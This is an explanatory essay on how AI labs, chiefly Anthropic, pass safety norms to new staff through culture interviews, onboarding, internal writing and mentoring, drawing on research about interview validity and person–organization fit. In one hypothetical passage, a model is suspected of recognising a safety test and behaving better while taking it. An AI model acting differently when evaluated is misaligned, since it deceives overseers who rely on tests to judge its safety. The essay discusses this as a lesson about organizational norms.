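# How AI labs pass safety norms to new hires: mission screening, onboarding, internal writing and mentoring

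## What it means to pass on a safety norm

Safety norms at an artificial intelligence (AI) lab are the expectations that staff share about how to act when safety conflicts with speed, revenue or convenience. They matter most at the frontier labs, which build the most capable AI systems and include OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. These labs began as small groups whose founders worried about what the technology might do, but they now employ thousands of people, most of whom arrived recently. At Anthropic, the best documented of the labs, Vendrov (2026) recalls an office of about forty people when he took a junior job there in the autumn of 2022 (*Some Memories of Early Anthropic*). Four years later the headcount was above 5,000, according to Nolan (2026) in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*. The labs face the practical problem of passing their early norms on to people who were not there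 when the norms formed, and organizational psychologists have studied versions of this problem for decades.

Suppose an engineer in her first month at such a lab is reading the logs of a safety test two days before a new model launches. She notices that a formatting bug cut off about half of the test questions, which were all requests for help with something dangerous. The model couldn't understand the fragments and declined to answer, and the scoring program counted those responses as proper refusals. The model therefore passed, even though only about half of the questions had properly tested it. She is new and may have misread the logs. If she is right, somebody has to fix the bug and rerun the test, the launch will be delayed, and colleagues she barely knows will have to work through the weekend.

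What would make her speak up?

### Values, rules, slogans and norms

A new hire may care a great deal about the dangers of AI, but a private value does less on its own than one might hope. She can still assume that somebody senior must have checked. A whole team can care and say nothing because each member takes the others' silence as a sign that they want to ship.

The lab may also have a written rule that no model launches until it passes the test. That rule doesn't help here, because the model officially passed. Rules cover the cases their writers foresaw. Even under a broader rule that staff must report every defect, she would have to judge what counts as a defect, and how hard to press if the first person she tells says it is probably fine.

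She learns even less from slogans. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, quotes this line from Anthropic's careers page: "At the end of the day, the mission is what we're all here for." She could agree with that completely and still have no idea what to do about a formatting bug.

A safety norm is a shared expectation about how staff act when safety conflicts with speed, revenue or convenience, backed by the reactions of colleagues. In the engineer's case, the norm exists if she expects her colleagues to want to know about the bug and to think less of her for keeping quiet, and if they do react that way. Much depends on those reactions. She and everyone watching learn the norm if the launch lead thanks her and moves the date, but she learns a different one just as quickly if the launch lead sighs and asks why she didn't raise it last week. Social pressure can work equally well for or against safety.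 *Diagnosing an Organization's Culture for Dysfunctional Behavioral Norms* quotes Allen (1980) as saying that norms often push people to act against their own wishes and goals. A colleague who privately wants to delay the launch can feel that pressure too.

Vendrov's memoir describes two such reactions. One evening the company brought in a sushi chef, and the next day a co-founder wrote on Slack that the dinner had set the wrong tone and that he would rather have served rice and beans. On another day, someone said at lunch that they were all there because they worried about existential risk, the danger that AI might destroy humanity or its future. A teammate of Vendrov's replied that some of them just thought the technology was cool. There was an awkward pause, then someone nodded and the conversation moved to another subject.

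The sushi post is about money rather than testing, but it shows enforcement that is quick, public and from someone whose opinion counts. Its effect was limited, since later in the memoir colleagues praise a visiting massage therapist on the same Slack, and his slots fill almost as soon as they appear. Vendrov wrote from memory and warns that he is describing one junior employee's experience, tilted towards the emotionally intense moments. His scenes are useful for seeing what a colleague's reaction was like, but much less useful for judging how often colleagues reacted that way.

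### Selection, socialization and attrition

Suppose the engineer does speak up. The lab may have hired her because she would have done so anywhere. This is selection, the shaping of a workforce by who applies and whom the organization hires. Or she may have arrived with no strong views and picked up the habit in four weeks through training, example, reward and correction, which is socialization. The people who would have told her to drop it may also have left the company last year. This is attrition, the shaping of a workforce by who leaves, and it can change what a newcomer meets without anybody having taught her anything.

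Someone who sees only that she spoke up cannot tell which of these explains it. The difference matters because each can fail separately. Selection can stop working when the applicant pool changes, and socialization when there are too few experienced people for the number of new hires.

In 1987, the psychologist Benjamin Schneider combined selection and attrition in his attraction–selection–attrition model. (He treats attraction as a separate step, while "selection" as defined above covers both who applies and who gets the job.) An organization attracts people who resemble its current staff, hires those who seem to fit best, and loses those who turn out not to fit, so its staff grow more alike over time. Schneider did not think this was healthy. *Do People Make the Place?* (Bretz, Ash and Dreher, 1988) summarizes his argument that staff who share a background and an outlook become worse at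 responding to outside threats and changes, so the organization stagnates and, unless somebody works against this trend, declines.

Bretz and colleagues then tested the attraction step. They gave a personality questionnaire covering fourteen needs to university students, nearly all in their final year, and showed them videotaped job interviews with two invented organizations, one that rewarded individual achievement and one that rewarded collective effort. Each student had to accept an offer from one of them. The students who chose different organizations differed only in their need for achievement, which is weak support for the idea that people are attracted to organizations that resemble them. The job offers weren't real, and neither organization had anything resembling a mission to prevent catastrophe, so the result applies only loosely to AI labs. Later research has also given more support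 to Schneider's broader claim that organizations grow more uniform. Still, the experiment is a reason to doubt that a lab with a strong public purpose will automatically attract the right people. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, seems to share this doubt. According to a source who spoke to Mills, he has questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons.

The standard account of socialization is Van Maanen and Schein's *Toward a theory of organizational socialization*, a 1977 working paper published in 1979. It defines socialization as the process by which someone "acquires the social knowledge and skills necessary to assume an organizational role" (quoted in *How long are newcomers new in different occupations?*). Under that definition, a newcomer has to learn what people in her position do, but she doesn't have to believe anything. The paper sorts the ways of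 bringing newcomers in along six dimensions. One, as QIC-WD's *Organizational Socialization* explains it, is how far newcomers go through the experience as a group or alone. An engineer who spends her first week in a class of thirty, hearing the same stories as everyone else, gets a different education from one who goes straight to a team with a deadline. Another dimension is whether an experienced colleague shows the newcomer how to do the job or she has to work it out herself, and a third is whether the organization affirms the person she already is or tries to remake her.

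In Schneider's model, the people who leave an organization are misfits, and their departure strengthens whatever norms the rest hold. But at AI labs, some of the people who left held the safety norms most strongly, so attrition deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. Seven OpenAI employees left and founded Anthropic in 2021. Several former employees told Nolan that the seven left mainly because they felt OpenAI's leadership was not serious enough about safety. In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic over safety concerns. These cases are consistent with the model, because a misfit is someone who does not fit the organization as it is now. A lab that has drifted from its founding norms can lose the people who still hold them.

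### Four means and four tests

Labs pass their norms to newcomers in four ways. A mission screen is any hiring step that accepts or rejects candidates based on their commitment to the organization's stated purpose, such as the culture interview that every Anthropic candidate takes. Onboarding is the teaching that new staff receive in their first weeks. Internal writing is the essays, memos and posts in which a lab's people explain their reasoning to one another. Amodei leads Anthropic's staff partly through essays and long Slack memos, according to a Washington Post article excerpted in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026). In mentoring, newcomers learn from veterans by working beside them and seeing what they do when a launch is close. The screen works through selection and the other three mostly through socialization, while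 attrition happens whether or not anyone plans it.

Whether these means succeed depends on what one counts as success. There are four tests:

1. Newcomers can state the norm.
2. They act on it when doing so costs them something.
3. It survives the departure of the people who taught it.
4. Staff can correct it when it is wrong.

The engineer could pass the first test by the end of her first week, with only an induction talk or an evening reading the lab's public documents. But her being able to recite the norm is weak evidence that she would pass the other tests, because a newcomer who wants to keep her job has good reason to give the expected answer, whatever she thinks. What she does on the Tuesday before a launch depends on things a quiz doesn't measure: how sure she is about the bug, whether she thinks her colleagues mean what they say, and what happened to the last person who held up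 a release.

It is hard to observe people making a sacrifice for a safety norm, because the norm has to conflict with something else they want, and following it has to mean a real loss. Anthropic's dealings with the US military show this difficulty for a whole company. It refused a deal that would have given the government unfettered use of its technology, and it lost government contracts as a result. But its Claude app went to the top of the US app store charts soon afterwards, and Mills points out that outsiders can't easily tell whether the refusal lost the company money on balance. Similarly, an engineer who delays a launch and gets the chief executive's public thanks has given up almost nothing. A brave decision by a company's leaders also reveals little about what someone four weeks into the job would do.

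The third test separates a norm from the influence of particular people. A team may raise every problem promptly while one respected veteran is there, then stop within months of her leaving. Schein (1983) takes up this problem at the scale of a company, asking how founders embed a culture and what happens when they give way to professional managers. Anthropic has not yet faced that handover. Its founders still run it, and according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its sale of shares to the public, a company that the co-founders own holds 50.1% of the vote on most stockholder matters.

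Anthropic's early years are also weak evidence of how well it can teach safety norms. Nolan reports that most of the first employees came from the AI safety community, and so they brought many of the norms with them. Selection had succeeded, leaving little need for socialization. Growth was a harder test, and five people, three of them former employees, told Nolan that Anthropic has at times struggled to maintain its safety-conscious culture. A spokesperson responded that the company remains true to its vision.

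The fourth test comes a year later, when everyone runs the repaired test before every launch and treats a pass as conclusive. The engineer begins to suspect that the newest model can recognize the test and behaves better while taking it. The norm of trusting the test has become a hazard. To say so, she has to tell the veterans that what they taught her is mistaken, which is much harder than reporting a bug. Schein (1968), in *Organizational Socialization and the Profession of Management*, warned that conforming too much to an organization's norms is dangerous, as is conforming too little.

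Some evidence suggests that what helps a norm last also makes it harder to correct. Ashforth and Saks, in *Socialization tactics*, surveyed business school graduates four months and ten months into new jobs. Those who had gone through more structured, organization-led socialization reported more commitment to their employer, more identification with it and less wish to quit. They also reported less "role innovation", meaning fewer attempts to change how their job was done and fewer successful changes. Commitment and low turnover would help a lab pass the third test, but the fourth requires something close to a readiness to change the job. The data were self-reported, the jobs were ordinary ones, and redesigning one's role is not the same as challenging a safety practice, so the finding makes the conflict plausible but doesn't show how large it would be at a lab.

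Vendrov's account suggests that correction can fail even in a lab that listens to objections, because a junior person may not yet be able to put them well. Within weeks of joining Anthropic he doubted, perhaps wrongly, that its high-level research on alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend) would hold up as the systems grew. But he thought his colleagues brilliant and the leadership very responsive to criticism, and he knew that he tended to like his own grand theories too much, so he told himself to be more open-minded and suppressed his doubts. In mid-December he still felt that the company was not doing what mattered. By then he found he could not win any of the arguments, and he decided that he had to work harder and come up with better ones.

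### What outsiders can see

The public record consists of company statements, press interviews, memoirs and financial filings, and most of it concerns Anthropic. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other labs may pass on safety norms in many ways that they have never described.

Each kind of document has its own slant. A careers page is meant to attract people who care about the mission, and the interview overview on Anthropic's careers page uses the word "mission" six times. A share prospectus has to reassure investors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argues that the company used its prospectus to sound as normal as possible and played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If he is right, a reader would underrate the norm from the prospectus alone and might overrate it from the careers page alone. Journalists can report what both leave out, but they rely on anonymous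 people whose memories differ. Mills, for example, found that applicants disagreed on the wording of a question in the culture interview.

Such sources are most useful for the first test, since they record what people at a lab say they believe. The other tests call for records that only the lab can assemble, such as how candidates' interview ratings compare with their conduct two years later, or who raised the problems that came up before each launch, how soon, and what happened to them afterwards. Even those records would miss the warnings that people decided not to give. If the engineer says nothing about the truncated questions, the launch goes ahead on time and the test stays on file as a pass.

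## How labs screen candidates for values

A lab can get engineers who report broken safety tests by hiring people who would report them anywhere. In its first years, Anthropic could partly rely on its applicants' backgrounds to find such people. Nolan reports that many early employees came from the AI safety community and from effective altruism, a movement whose followers use evidence to try to work out how their giving can help others most. Effective altruists came to see AI as one of the most neglected risks facing humanity. Candidates who had already chosen to work on that risk didn't need much questioning about whether they cared about it.

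People now also have financial reasons to apply. When Fortune (2025) described Anthropic's application form in May 2025, the company was worth $61.5 billion. It ended its first day of public trading in November 2026 at about $1.76 trillion, though it has since fallen closer to $1 trillion. One of Amodei's concerns about newer employees is that they are coming for the money rather than the mission, according to a source in Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026).

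Anthropic's main answer to the problem is the culture interview. Much of what is known about it comes from anonymous candidates and former employees.

### From application to offer

Candidates first write about the mission in their applications. In 2025 Anthropic's application form included the question "Why Anthropic?", with room for 200 to 400 words. The company at first wanted applicants to write without AI so that it could judge how well they communicated on their own, but it had relaxed this by July. Anthropic's *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* (2025) tells applicants to write the first draft themselves and then use Claude, the company's AI model, to refine it.

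This essay serves as a mission screen if recruiters turn applicants down because of the reasons they give in it, and as a writing test if recruiters read it only for clear prose.

Candidates who get further go through up to five rounds of interviews and tests, including the culture interview, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans AI tools during job interviews*, which cites Bloomberg Businessweek. Candidates have to do live interviews without AI unless Anthropic tells them otherwise. Anthropic's staff use Claude to develop interview questions, transcribe interviews and find people to approach, but they don't let it make hiring decisions. The search for people to approach shapes the pool before anyone has answered a question about values. If it kept turning up people from the same few universities and companies, it would limit whom later interviews could select.

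Anthropic does not negotiate pay, a source told Mills. Technical hires can't negotiate rank either, because everyone on the technical side, from new hire to founding executive, has the title "Member of Technical Staff", according to Meyer in *Mission as Management*. These terms may put off some people who care a lot about status or enjoy haggling. This would screen candidates only weakly, though, because the pay is high enough that plenty of people with no interest in the mission would accept the first offer.

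### Who takes the interview and who conducts it

Every candidate takes the culture interview. This included applicants for back-office and policy roles, according to a Washington Post report excerpted on Slashdot, which cites former employees and an old copy of the company's careers page.

It can make sense to question even an accountant about AI safety, because a safety norm depends on how colleagues react, and the colleagues who react to a delayed launch aren't all researchers. Suppose a salesperson has promised a customer the new model by Thursday, but a new engineer in testing files a bug report that delays the launch by a week. The salesperson then has to make an embarrassing phone call to the customer. If the salesperson complains to the launch lead that the engineer is fussy, they help to weaken the norm.

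The rule of interviewing everyone is hardest to uphold with the candidates a lab wants most. Axios reported that John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize in Chemistry, left Google for Anthropic in the summer of 2026. A company has strong reasons to go easy on such a recruit, because failing a famous scientist in the culture interview means giving up a valuable hire for the sake of its norms. But if famous scientists can't fail, the interview is a formality for the people whose example newcomers are most likely to follow.

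The interviewers are employees nominated for the task. Meyer writes that they need at least 30 days' tenure and must first complete a multi-stage training in the company's culture. This account is second-hand, as Meyer's essay draws on the profile of Anthropic that Harry Booth and Billy Perrigo wrote for TIME in March 2026. Booth writes in *Behind my first TIME cover* that he spent three days in the company's headquarters and interviewed nearly a dozen executives and researchers for the profile.

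Meyer sees the tenure rule as a way to keep people who are still learning the culture from interviewing candidates. Thirty days is a short time to learn it. Meyer puts Anthropic's headcount at 2,500, and by November Nolan put it above 5,000, so at least half of the staff in November had arrived within roughly the previous eight months. Unless the company strongly favours veterans when it chooses interviewers, some interviewers will have been candidates themselves quite recently. A good training course could still teach them which questions to ask and what a poor answer sounds like. It would be harder to teach them what the company did the last time a safety concern conflicted with a launch, because they weren't there.

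Who nominates the interviewers also matters, but labs have not made this public. A manager with six vacancies to fill has a reason to nominate lenient interviewers. Founders might nominate people who remind them of themselves, and the screen would then favour a certain personality as much as a commitment to safety.

### What interviewers ask

A former employee told Mills that Anthropic suggests questions to its interviewers but does not fully script the conversation. According to The Decoder, the interviews include questions about ethical dilemmas and candidates' values and worldview, and are reportedly more intense than similar ones at other companies.

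The best-known question is about money. One applicant told Mills that the interviewer described a future in which Anthropic gives up on AI because of safety and its shares become worthless, then asked how they would feel. Others remembered a milder question about safety trade-offs that could reduce revenue. Meyer gives a third version, from the TIME profile, in which the interviewer asks whether the candidate would be willing to lose the value of their stock if Anthropic held back models because it couldn't guarantee that they were safe.

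A sensible person could answer these similar-sounding versions differently, because someone can feel terrible about losing their savings and still accept the decision that caused the loss. Mills quotes a post on Blind, an anonymous forum for discussing employers, by a candidate who told the interviewer they would not be happy if the stock went to zero. The candidate wanted to do good and stay ethical while building a business that could sustain itself. They wrote that the interviewer "didn't seem to like that answer."

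That is one candidate's impression, and the interviewer may have disliked something else. But if interviewers do mark people down for such an answer, they are making a mistake, because safety norms don't require anyone to be happy about losing money. The candidate honestly answered an awkward question from someone with power over their career, which is close to what the engineer with the truncated test has to do.

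With a loose script, a candidate's result depends partly on which questions the interviewer happens to ask. Someone who would accept a bad quarter for the sake of safety, but would fight any decision that destroyed the company, will pass if asked about lost revenue but have to fail or lie if asked about the stock going to zero. However, a loose script also lets the interviewer follow up on a vague answer, which a fixed list of questions doesn't allow.

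Interviewers also ask candidates to describe a moral quandary they have faced and how they handled it. Because the event happened, the interviewer can press for details such as who objected, what the candidate stood to lose, and whether they would do the same again. Interviewers reportedly ask candidates to defend an unusual belief as well. The Decoder writes that Anthropic expects candidates to think critically about the company, so someone who agrees with every word of its public documents may not make the best impression.

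At least one candidate had the opposite impression. Republic World's *‘Support Open Source, Get Rejected?’ Anthropic Hiring Sparks ‘Culture Bias’ Row Online* describes an anonymous post by someone who felt that the conversation tested their viewpoints more than their skills. This is weak evidence, since the candidate had been turned down and nobody else in the room has given an account. Still, both descriptions could be true, because an interviewer can invite criticism of the company and then think less of a candidate whose criticism they dislike.

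### How old the interview is

Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, has said that the company has had a culture interview "since day one". Two former employees told Mills that the stock question was not previously part of the process. Posts on Blind indicate that candidates were getting the question in 2025.

These accounts don't really conflict, because the interview's questions could have changed while its name stayed the same. The archived careers page that the Post consulted, from May 2022, confirms that the culture interview existed when the company was about a year old. The former employees may be right that the stock question came later, or their interviewers may not have used it.

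A later start would make sense, because a candidate's promise to give up shares means more when the shares could pay for a house than it did in 2022, when they might never have been worth anything. Daniela Amodei also told Bain Capital Ventures, in *Anthropic’s Daniela Amodei on How To Maintain Your Startup’s Culture in Hypergrowth*, that screening for culture was as important as ever while the company was growing so fast.

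If the questions did change, newcomers can infer less than it seems from the fact that everyone passed the culture interview, because a researcher from 2022 and one from 2026 may have passed quite different tests. The early version didn't produce a staff who all worried about existential risk. In Vendrov's memoir, a teammate said at lunch that some of them just thought the technology was cool. That teammate had presumably passed the early interview, if Daniela Amodei is right about the date, so either the interviewer didn't mind this view or the subject never came up.

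### What happens to those who do badly

Meyer writes that Anthropic will reject technically brilliant candidates who can't answer the stock question honestly. That would mean a bad interview is enough to rule someone out, but no public document sets out how the company scores the interview or who can overrule a bad result.

Suppose a lab runs five interview rounds, four technical and one on culture, and marks each out of ten. One finalist averages 9 in the technical rounds and gets a 2 for culture. The other averages 7 and gets a 9. If the lab averages all five marks, the first finalist wins by 7.6 to 7.4. If a culture mark below 5 rules a candidate out, the second gets the job. Under either system, the lab could truthfully tell the public that every candidate takes a culture interview.

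A veto matters only if interviewers use it. If they pass 98 of every 100 candidates, the interview mostly screens out people who behave outrageously or haven't tried to find out what the company does.

The accounts of rejected candidates are inconclusive. The candidate in Republic World's story reportedly received feedback asking them to "reflect" and consider getting in touch again. That would be unusual feedback for a failed coding test, which suggests that values played some part. An Anthropic hiring manager told another unsuccessful candidate by text message that the culture interview was "a bit of an 'are you ready for the cult' interview", according to the Post, which reviewed a screenshot.

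The text was surely a joke, and it doesn't show how anyone scored the interview. But it came from a hiring manager, who was presumably trying to fill a post and knew something about the interview. A candidate who reads such a message before an interview learns to show enthusiasm. If interviewers reward that enthusiasm, they will select for people who are good at showing it, and those people aren't obviously more likely to delay a launch.

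### Belief, character and cost

The reported questions test at least three things: whether candidates believe that AI poses serious risks, whether they have the right character (here, candour and enough humility to admit mistakes and take correction well), and whether they would give up money, status or comfort for safety. A lab could hire people who are strong on one of these and weak on the others.

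| What Anthropic reportedly asks about | What it mainly tests |
|---|---|
| Why the candidate wants to work there | Belief |
| The candidate's worldview | Belief |
| An unusual belief, which the candidate has to defend | Character |
| The candidate's criticisms of Anthropic | Character |
| A moral quandary and how the candidate handled it | Character, and cost if they lost something by it |
| A safety decision that cuts revenue or sends the stock to zero | Willingness to bear a cost |

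Three colleagues might have found the truncated questions instead of the engineer. The first thinks there is a one in five chance that AI will destroy humanity, but has never contradicted a manager. The second thinks such fears are overblown, but was brought up to report every defect they see. The third believes in the risk and speaks plainly about it, but has borrowed heavily against their shares and badly needs the launch to go well. Only the second will certainly send the message, yet a lab that screened for belief alone would have rejected that person and hired the other two.

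Belief is still useful. If the launch lead replies that the bug is probably harmless, the second colleague, who doesn't think much is at stake, may not ask further. Someone who takes the risk seriously has a reason to ask how anyone knows that. Belief also helps people notice problems that aren't on any checklist.

Concern about AI risk is hard to screen for, because more of it isn't always better from the lab's point of view. In a 2022 memo that the Post quotes, Dario Amodei put the chance that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most kinds of work) would destroy or permanently stunt humanity at 20 to 30 percent. Someone who thinks the figure is 2 percent could still want every safety test to work properly, while someone who thinks it is 60 percent may conclude that no company should build the technology at all. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Nolan reports,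 more than a hundred people stood outside its headquarters to demand a ban on using AI systems to build more powerful ones. Most of them would already agree that AI is dangerous, but they would probably fail a mission screen, because Anthropic's mission also includes the claim that it helps for a careful company to be at the frontier.

Questions about belief can also extend beyond AI risk. The Post lists some views that people inside Anthropic treat as obvious, including that the United States must limit China's AI development and that Claude might be conscious. A person can reject both and still be excellent at reporting a defective test. There is no report that interviewers require candidates to hold these views, but an interviewer who no longer notices that they are controversial might easily mistake disagreement for a lack of seriousness.

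Character is closer to what most safety norms require day to day. Anthropic seems to value it outside the culture interview as well. Boris Cherny, the head of its coding product Claude Code, explained why people with low ego are a must, according to a June 2026 Fortune headline. Low ego matters both in reporting a bug and in receiving the report. The engineer has to risk looking foolish if she has misread the logs, and the launch lead has to accept that someone four weeks into the job found something the team had missed.

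The stock question tests whether an employee would accept a sacrifice that, in every reported version, the company's leaders have already chosen. The engineer has to act before anyone has decided anything, and start a process that will take up her colleagues' weekend. Plenty of people would accept a sacrifice that their chief executive announced to everyone at once, but would never send the launch lead an unwelcome message at six in the evening.

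The sacrifices also differ in size. Anthropic may never abandon its AI ambitions, but its staff face small sacrifices all the time, such as missing a deadline or getting a reputation for being difficult. For the engineer's case, it might be better to ask when the candidate last delayed something their colleagues wanted finished, and how those colleagues took it. An interviewer can steer the moral quandary question toward this.

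The stock question is hypothetical because the candidate owns no shares yet, although Meyer calls it a filter and not a hypothetical. The candidate loses nothing by saying yes, and may have paid a coach to help them say it well.

### Other labs

Outsiders know far less about how other labs screen for values, and a lab that has published nothing may still do it.

OpenAI has a mission it could screen for, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, but it is much less clear how hard it tests candidates' commitment to it. Miles Brundage, who worked on policy there until 2024, remarked in August 2026 that the company had hired many people who were ignorant of its mission. This is one former insider's opinion, and he left before many of the current staff arrived. If he is right, any screening OpenAI does fails to reliably test whether candidates know the mission.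 Even so, someone who doesn't know it might be as candid as anyone at Anthropic and might promptly report the truncated questions.

Google has long screened applicants for general conduct by assessing "Googleyness", its term for traits such as intellectual humility and comfort with ambiguity. These traits overlap with the ones people need to uphold safety norms, but a candidate could do well on the assessment without having thought about the dangers of AI. The practice is also weak evidence of how Google DeepMind, one part of a very large company, screens its own researchers.

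Daniel Freeman left Google and joined Anthropic's red team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses. He says in Meyer's essay that Anthropic's competitors contain fiefs "that all care about different things", and that he has never felt this at Anthropic. The culture interview could be part of the reason, but so could Anthropic's youth and its much smaller size. Freeman also chose to move from one company to the other, so he isn't a neutral judge of the two.

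Most public information about Meta's AI recruiting concerns money. Axios reports that the company spent heavily to recruit leading researchers for its superintelligence group, and that several of them soon left, some for OpenAI. Their departures are consistent with the idea that people who join for pay will also leave for pay, but some may have left because they cared about something Meta didn't offer. The departures also don't show that Meta never asked candidates about their values.

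The actions of staff at other labs are further evidence that a lab may employ people who would pass a values screen even if it hasn't said that it uses one. In early 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Meyer reports that more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, then backed Anthropic in a court filing, in their personal capacities. The head of OpenAI's robotics team resigned over her own company's quick deal with the Pentagon. She gave up her job over a principle without ever having had to pass Anthropic's culture interview, in which candidates only have to say that they would give up their stock.

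## What a values interview can and cannot detect

The case for screening candidates for their values rests on three premises:

1. Some candidates are committed to safety before a lab hires them, and others are not.
2. An interview can tell the two groups apart.
3. The commitment that an interviewer finds predicts how people act later, when acting on it costs them something.

The screen fails if any of these assumptions is false. If the engineer who found the truncated test questions learned to care about such things from a colleague in her second week, no interviewer could have detected that commitment before she was hired. If she always cared, but a rival candidate who didn't care had rehearsed equally good answers, the lab hired her by luck. And even if the interviewer judged her correctly, she might still have dropped the matter once the launch lead told her that the bug was probably harmless.

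Psychologists judge hiring methods by their predictive validity, the correlation between a score at hiring and later behaviour on the job. At 0, the score predicts no better than chance, and at 1 it predicts everyone's behaviour exactly. A high correlation for a values interview would mean that the interview had picked up something real and that it mattered at work. If the correlation were low, an employer couldn't tell whether the interview had failed to pick up anything real or had picked up something that didn't matter at work.

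### Whether the commitment comes first

The AI safety people who joined Anthropic early were clearly committed to safety before they arrived. Interviewers can be less sure about a 24-year-old programmer who has never delayed anything bigger than a class project. If they ask whether she would delay a launch, she can only guess. She may be sincere and still guess wrong, and an interviewer who is good at detecting lies won't notice the mistake.

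Commitment can also fade. Vendrov writes that Anthropic told him he could help set its strategy for putting AI to beneficial use. By November he had found that others had already made most of the decisions, and that the company was pursuing customer support automation because it needed revenue. His motivation fell. When he told his manager he wasn't working on the projects he believed in, the manager advised him to work longer hours so he could fit them in as well. An accurate assessment of his commitment in October could have been out of date by Christmas.

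A field experiment in Sierra Leone suggests that what happens after hiring can matter more than who gets hired. *Effects of economic and social incentives on bureaucratic quality* describes three ways of improving the work of local agricultural workers who report animal disease: better recruitment, community monitoring, and financial incentives. Monitoring and financial incentives made a difference, but recruitment changed little. Reporting a sick cow is somewhat like reporting a broken test at an AI lab, but these workers did not face the prospect of delaying a model launch.

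People differ before they are hired, and some report defects in every job they hold. A lab that wants to find those people has to rely on the interview.

### What interviews predict

For about two decades, psychologists relied on estimates from 1998 that made most hiring methods look better than they are. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, traced much of the problem to how researchers had corrected for range restriction. If a company hires only people who scored 8 or more out of 10 in an interview, its employees' scores barely differ, so they can't predict much about which employees will do well, even if the interview screened out weak candidates well. Researchers therefore adjust the correlation between scores and job performance upwards to estimate what it would be among all applicants. But about 80% of the studies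 had tested people who already had the job, and whose employers had almost never used the method being studied to choose them. Their scores still varied widely, so the adjustment was far too large.

*Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023), by the same researchers, compares the old and new figures. In a structured interview, the interviewer asks every candidate the same planned questions and scores the answers on a common scale, while an unstructured interview is closer to a conversation.

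| Hiring method | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate | Of 100 candidates in the top half by score, how many prove to be in the top half by performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | .51 | .42 | 64 |
| Work sample test | .54 | .33 | 61 |
| Integrity test | .41 | .31 | 60 |
| Unstructured interview | .38 | .19 | 56 |

The last column converts the revised estimates into numbers of people, assuming that scores and performance both follow a bell curve. A coin toss would give 50, so a structured interview is a real help, while an unstructured one is only slightly better than chance. The results also vary a great deal between settings, and in about one in ten, the validity of a structured interview would be below .18.

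Anthropic's loosely scripted culture interview lies somewhere between the two kinds, but it would be a mistake to apply a number between .19 and .42 to it. These figures are for overall job performance, and most of the interviews behind them asked about ordinary work. *Revisiting predictor criterion construct congruence* (2023), a reply to Sackett and colleagues, points out that a method of assessment is not the same thing as the quality it assesses. Written exams can test French or chemistry, but their average accuracy wouldn't show how well one tests courage.

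Integrity tests, which are questionnaires about honesty and attitudes to breaking rules, are more relevant here. Their average correlation of .31 is respectable, but it varies across studies even more than the one for structured interviews, and it is also a correlation with overall job performance.

### Fit and what it predicts

Research on person–organization fit bears more directly on values interviews. Fit is the match between a person and an organization in values, and in some studies in things like goals or personality, as rated by that person or by others. *The Use of Person–Organization Fit in Employment Decision Making* (Arthur, Bell and colleagues, 2006) pooled 36 correlations between fit and job performance and found an average of .15. The average correlation between fit and staying in the job was higher, at .24. For shared values alone, the averages were .14 for performance and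 .38 for staying, though the .38 is based on only five correlations.

*Consequences of Individuals’ Fit at Work* (Kristof-Brown, Zimmerman and Johnson, 2005) reviewed 172 studies of several kinds of fit. Fit with the organization had even weaker correlations with overall performance (.07) and staying (.14), but much stronger ones with job satisfaction (.44) and commitment to the employer (.51). A lab that hires for fit can therefore expect contented staff, some of whom will stay longer than they otherwise would. But an engineer could be happy at the lab for ten years without reporting a bug.

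One of their results looks more promising. Fit had a correlation of .27 with contextual performance, meaning help beyond the core tasks of the job, such as assisting a colleague. Reporting somebody else's broken test might count. But the correlation depended on who did the rating. It was .45 when one person rated both fit and helpfulness, and .06 when different people rated them, although the .06 comes from only three studies. The higher figure may reflect managers giving employees they like good marks for everything.

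None of this research measured safety conduct, such as how often someone delayed a launch or contradicted a manager about a risk. The reviews measured performance ratings, resignations and job satisfaction. Safety conduct could even lower a performance rating, for example if an engineer delays a launch and the launch lead writes her annual review. An interview that was excellent at finding people like her could then have zero or negative predictive validity.

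The research is also hard to apply to hiring because, as Arthur and colleagues found, all the performance studies measured fit in people who already had the job. Applicants have a much stronger reason to lie about their values than employees filling in a researcher's questionnaire. OPM's *Job-Fit Measures*, a guide from the US government's personnel office, describes research on using fit to screen people out as still in its infancy.

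### What interviewers respond to

Interviewers respond to something they call fit. In the studies that Kristof-Brown and colleagues reviewed, job offers had a correlation of .50 with direct judgements of how well a candidate fitted the organization. When researchers calculated fit by comparing separate descriptions of the candidate and the organization, the correlation with job offers was .03. Each figure comes from only six studies, and a good interviewer may notice things that a comparison of questionnaires misses. But the gap is large enough to suspect that interviewers were often responding to something other than shared values.

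For *Hiring as Cultural Matching* (2012), the sociologist Lauren Rivera interviewed 120 people who hired for top law firms, investment banks and consultancies, and spent nine months observing recruitment at one firm. At interview, they most often judged candidates by how similar the candidates were to them. More than half ranked cultural fit as the most important criterion at that stage, above analytical thinking and communication. By fit they mostly meant how candidates spent their free time. Rivera showed some of them invented CVs, including one for "Blake", who played lacrosse and squash. A hiring manager at a law firm that saw itself as scrappy rejected him because of his sports, while one at a more upmarket investment bank picked him partly because he played lacrosse.

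These firms had told interviewers to look for fit and given them very little training. Anthropic trains its interviewers and has them ask about moral choices, so they should do better, but they could still make a similar mistake. A candidate who says "x-risk" and reads the same blogs as the interviewer may seem more serious about safety than a hospital pharmacist who has spent ten years refusing to fill doubtful prescriptions. The pharmacist has far more practice at what the lab needs, but may describe it in words the interviewer doesn't associate with AI safety.

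### Faking and coaching

Some candidates for AI jobs pay thousands of dollars for private coaching or mock interviews, according to a Bloomberg report that Mills cites. The founder of one coaching company told Bloomberg that the expense makes sense if it raises a candidate's salary by $200,000. Much of the money presumably goes to technical preparation, but candidates can prepare for the culture interview too.

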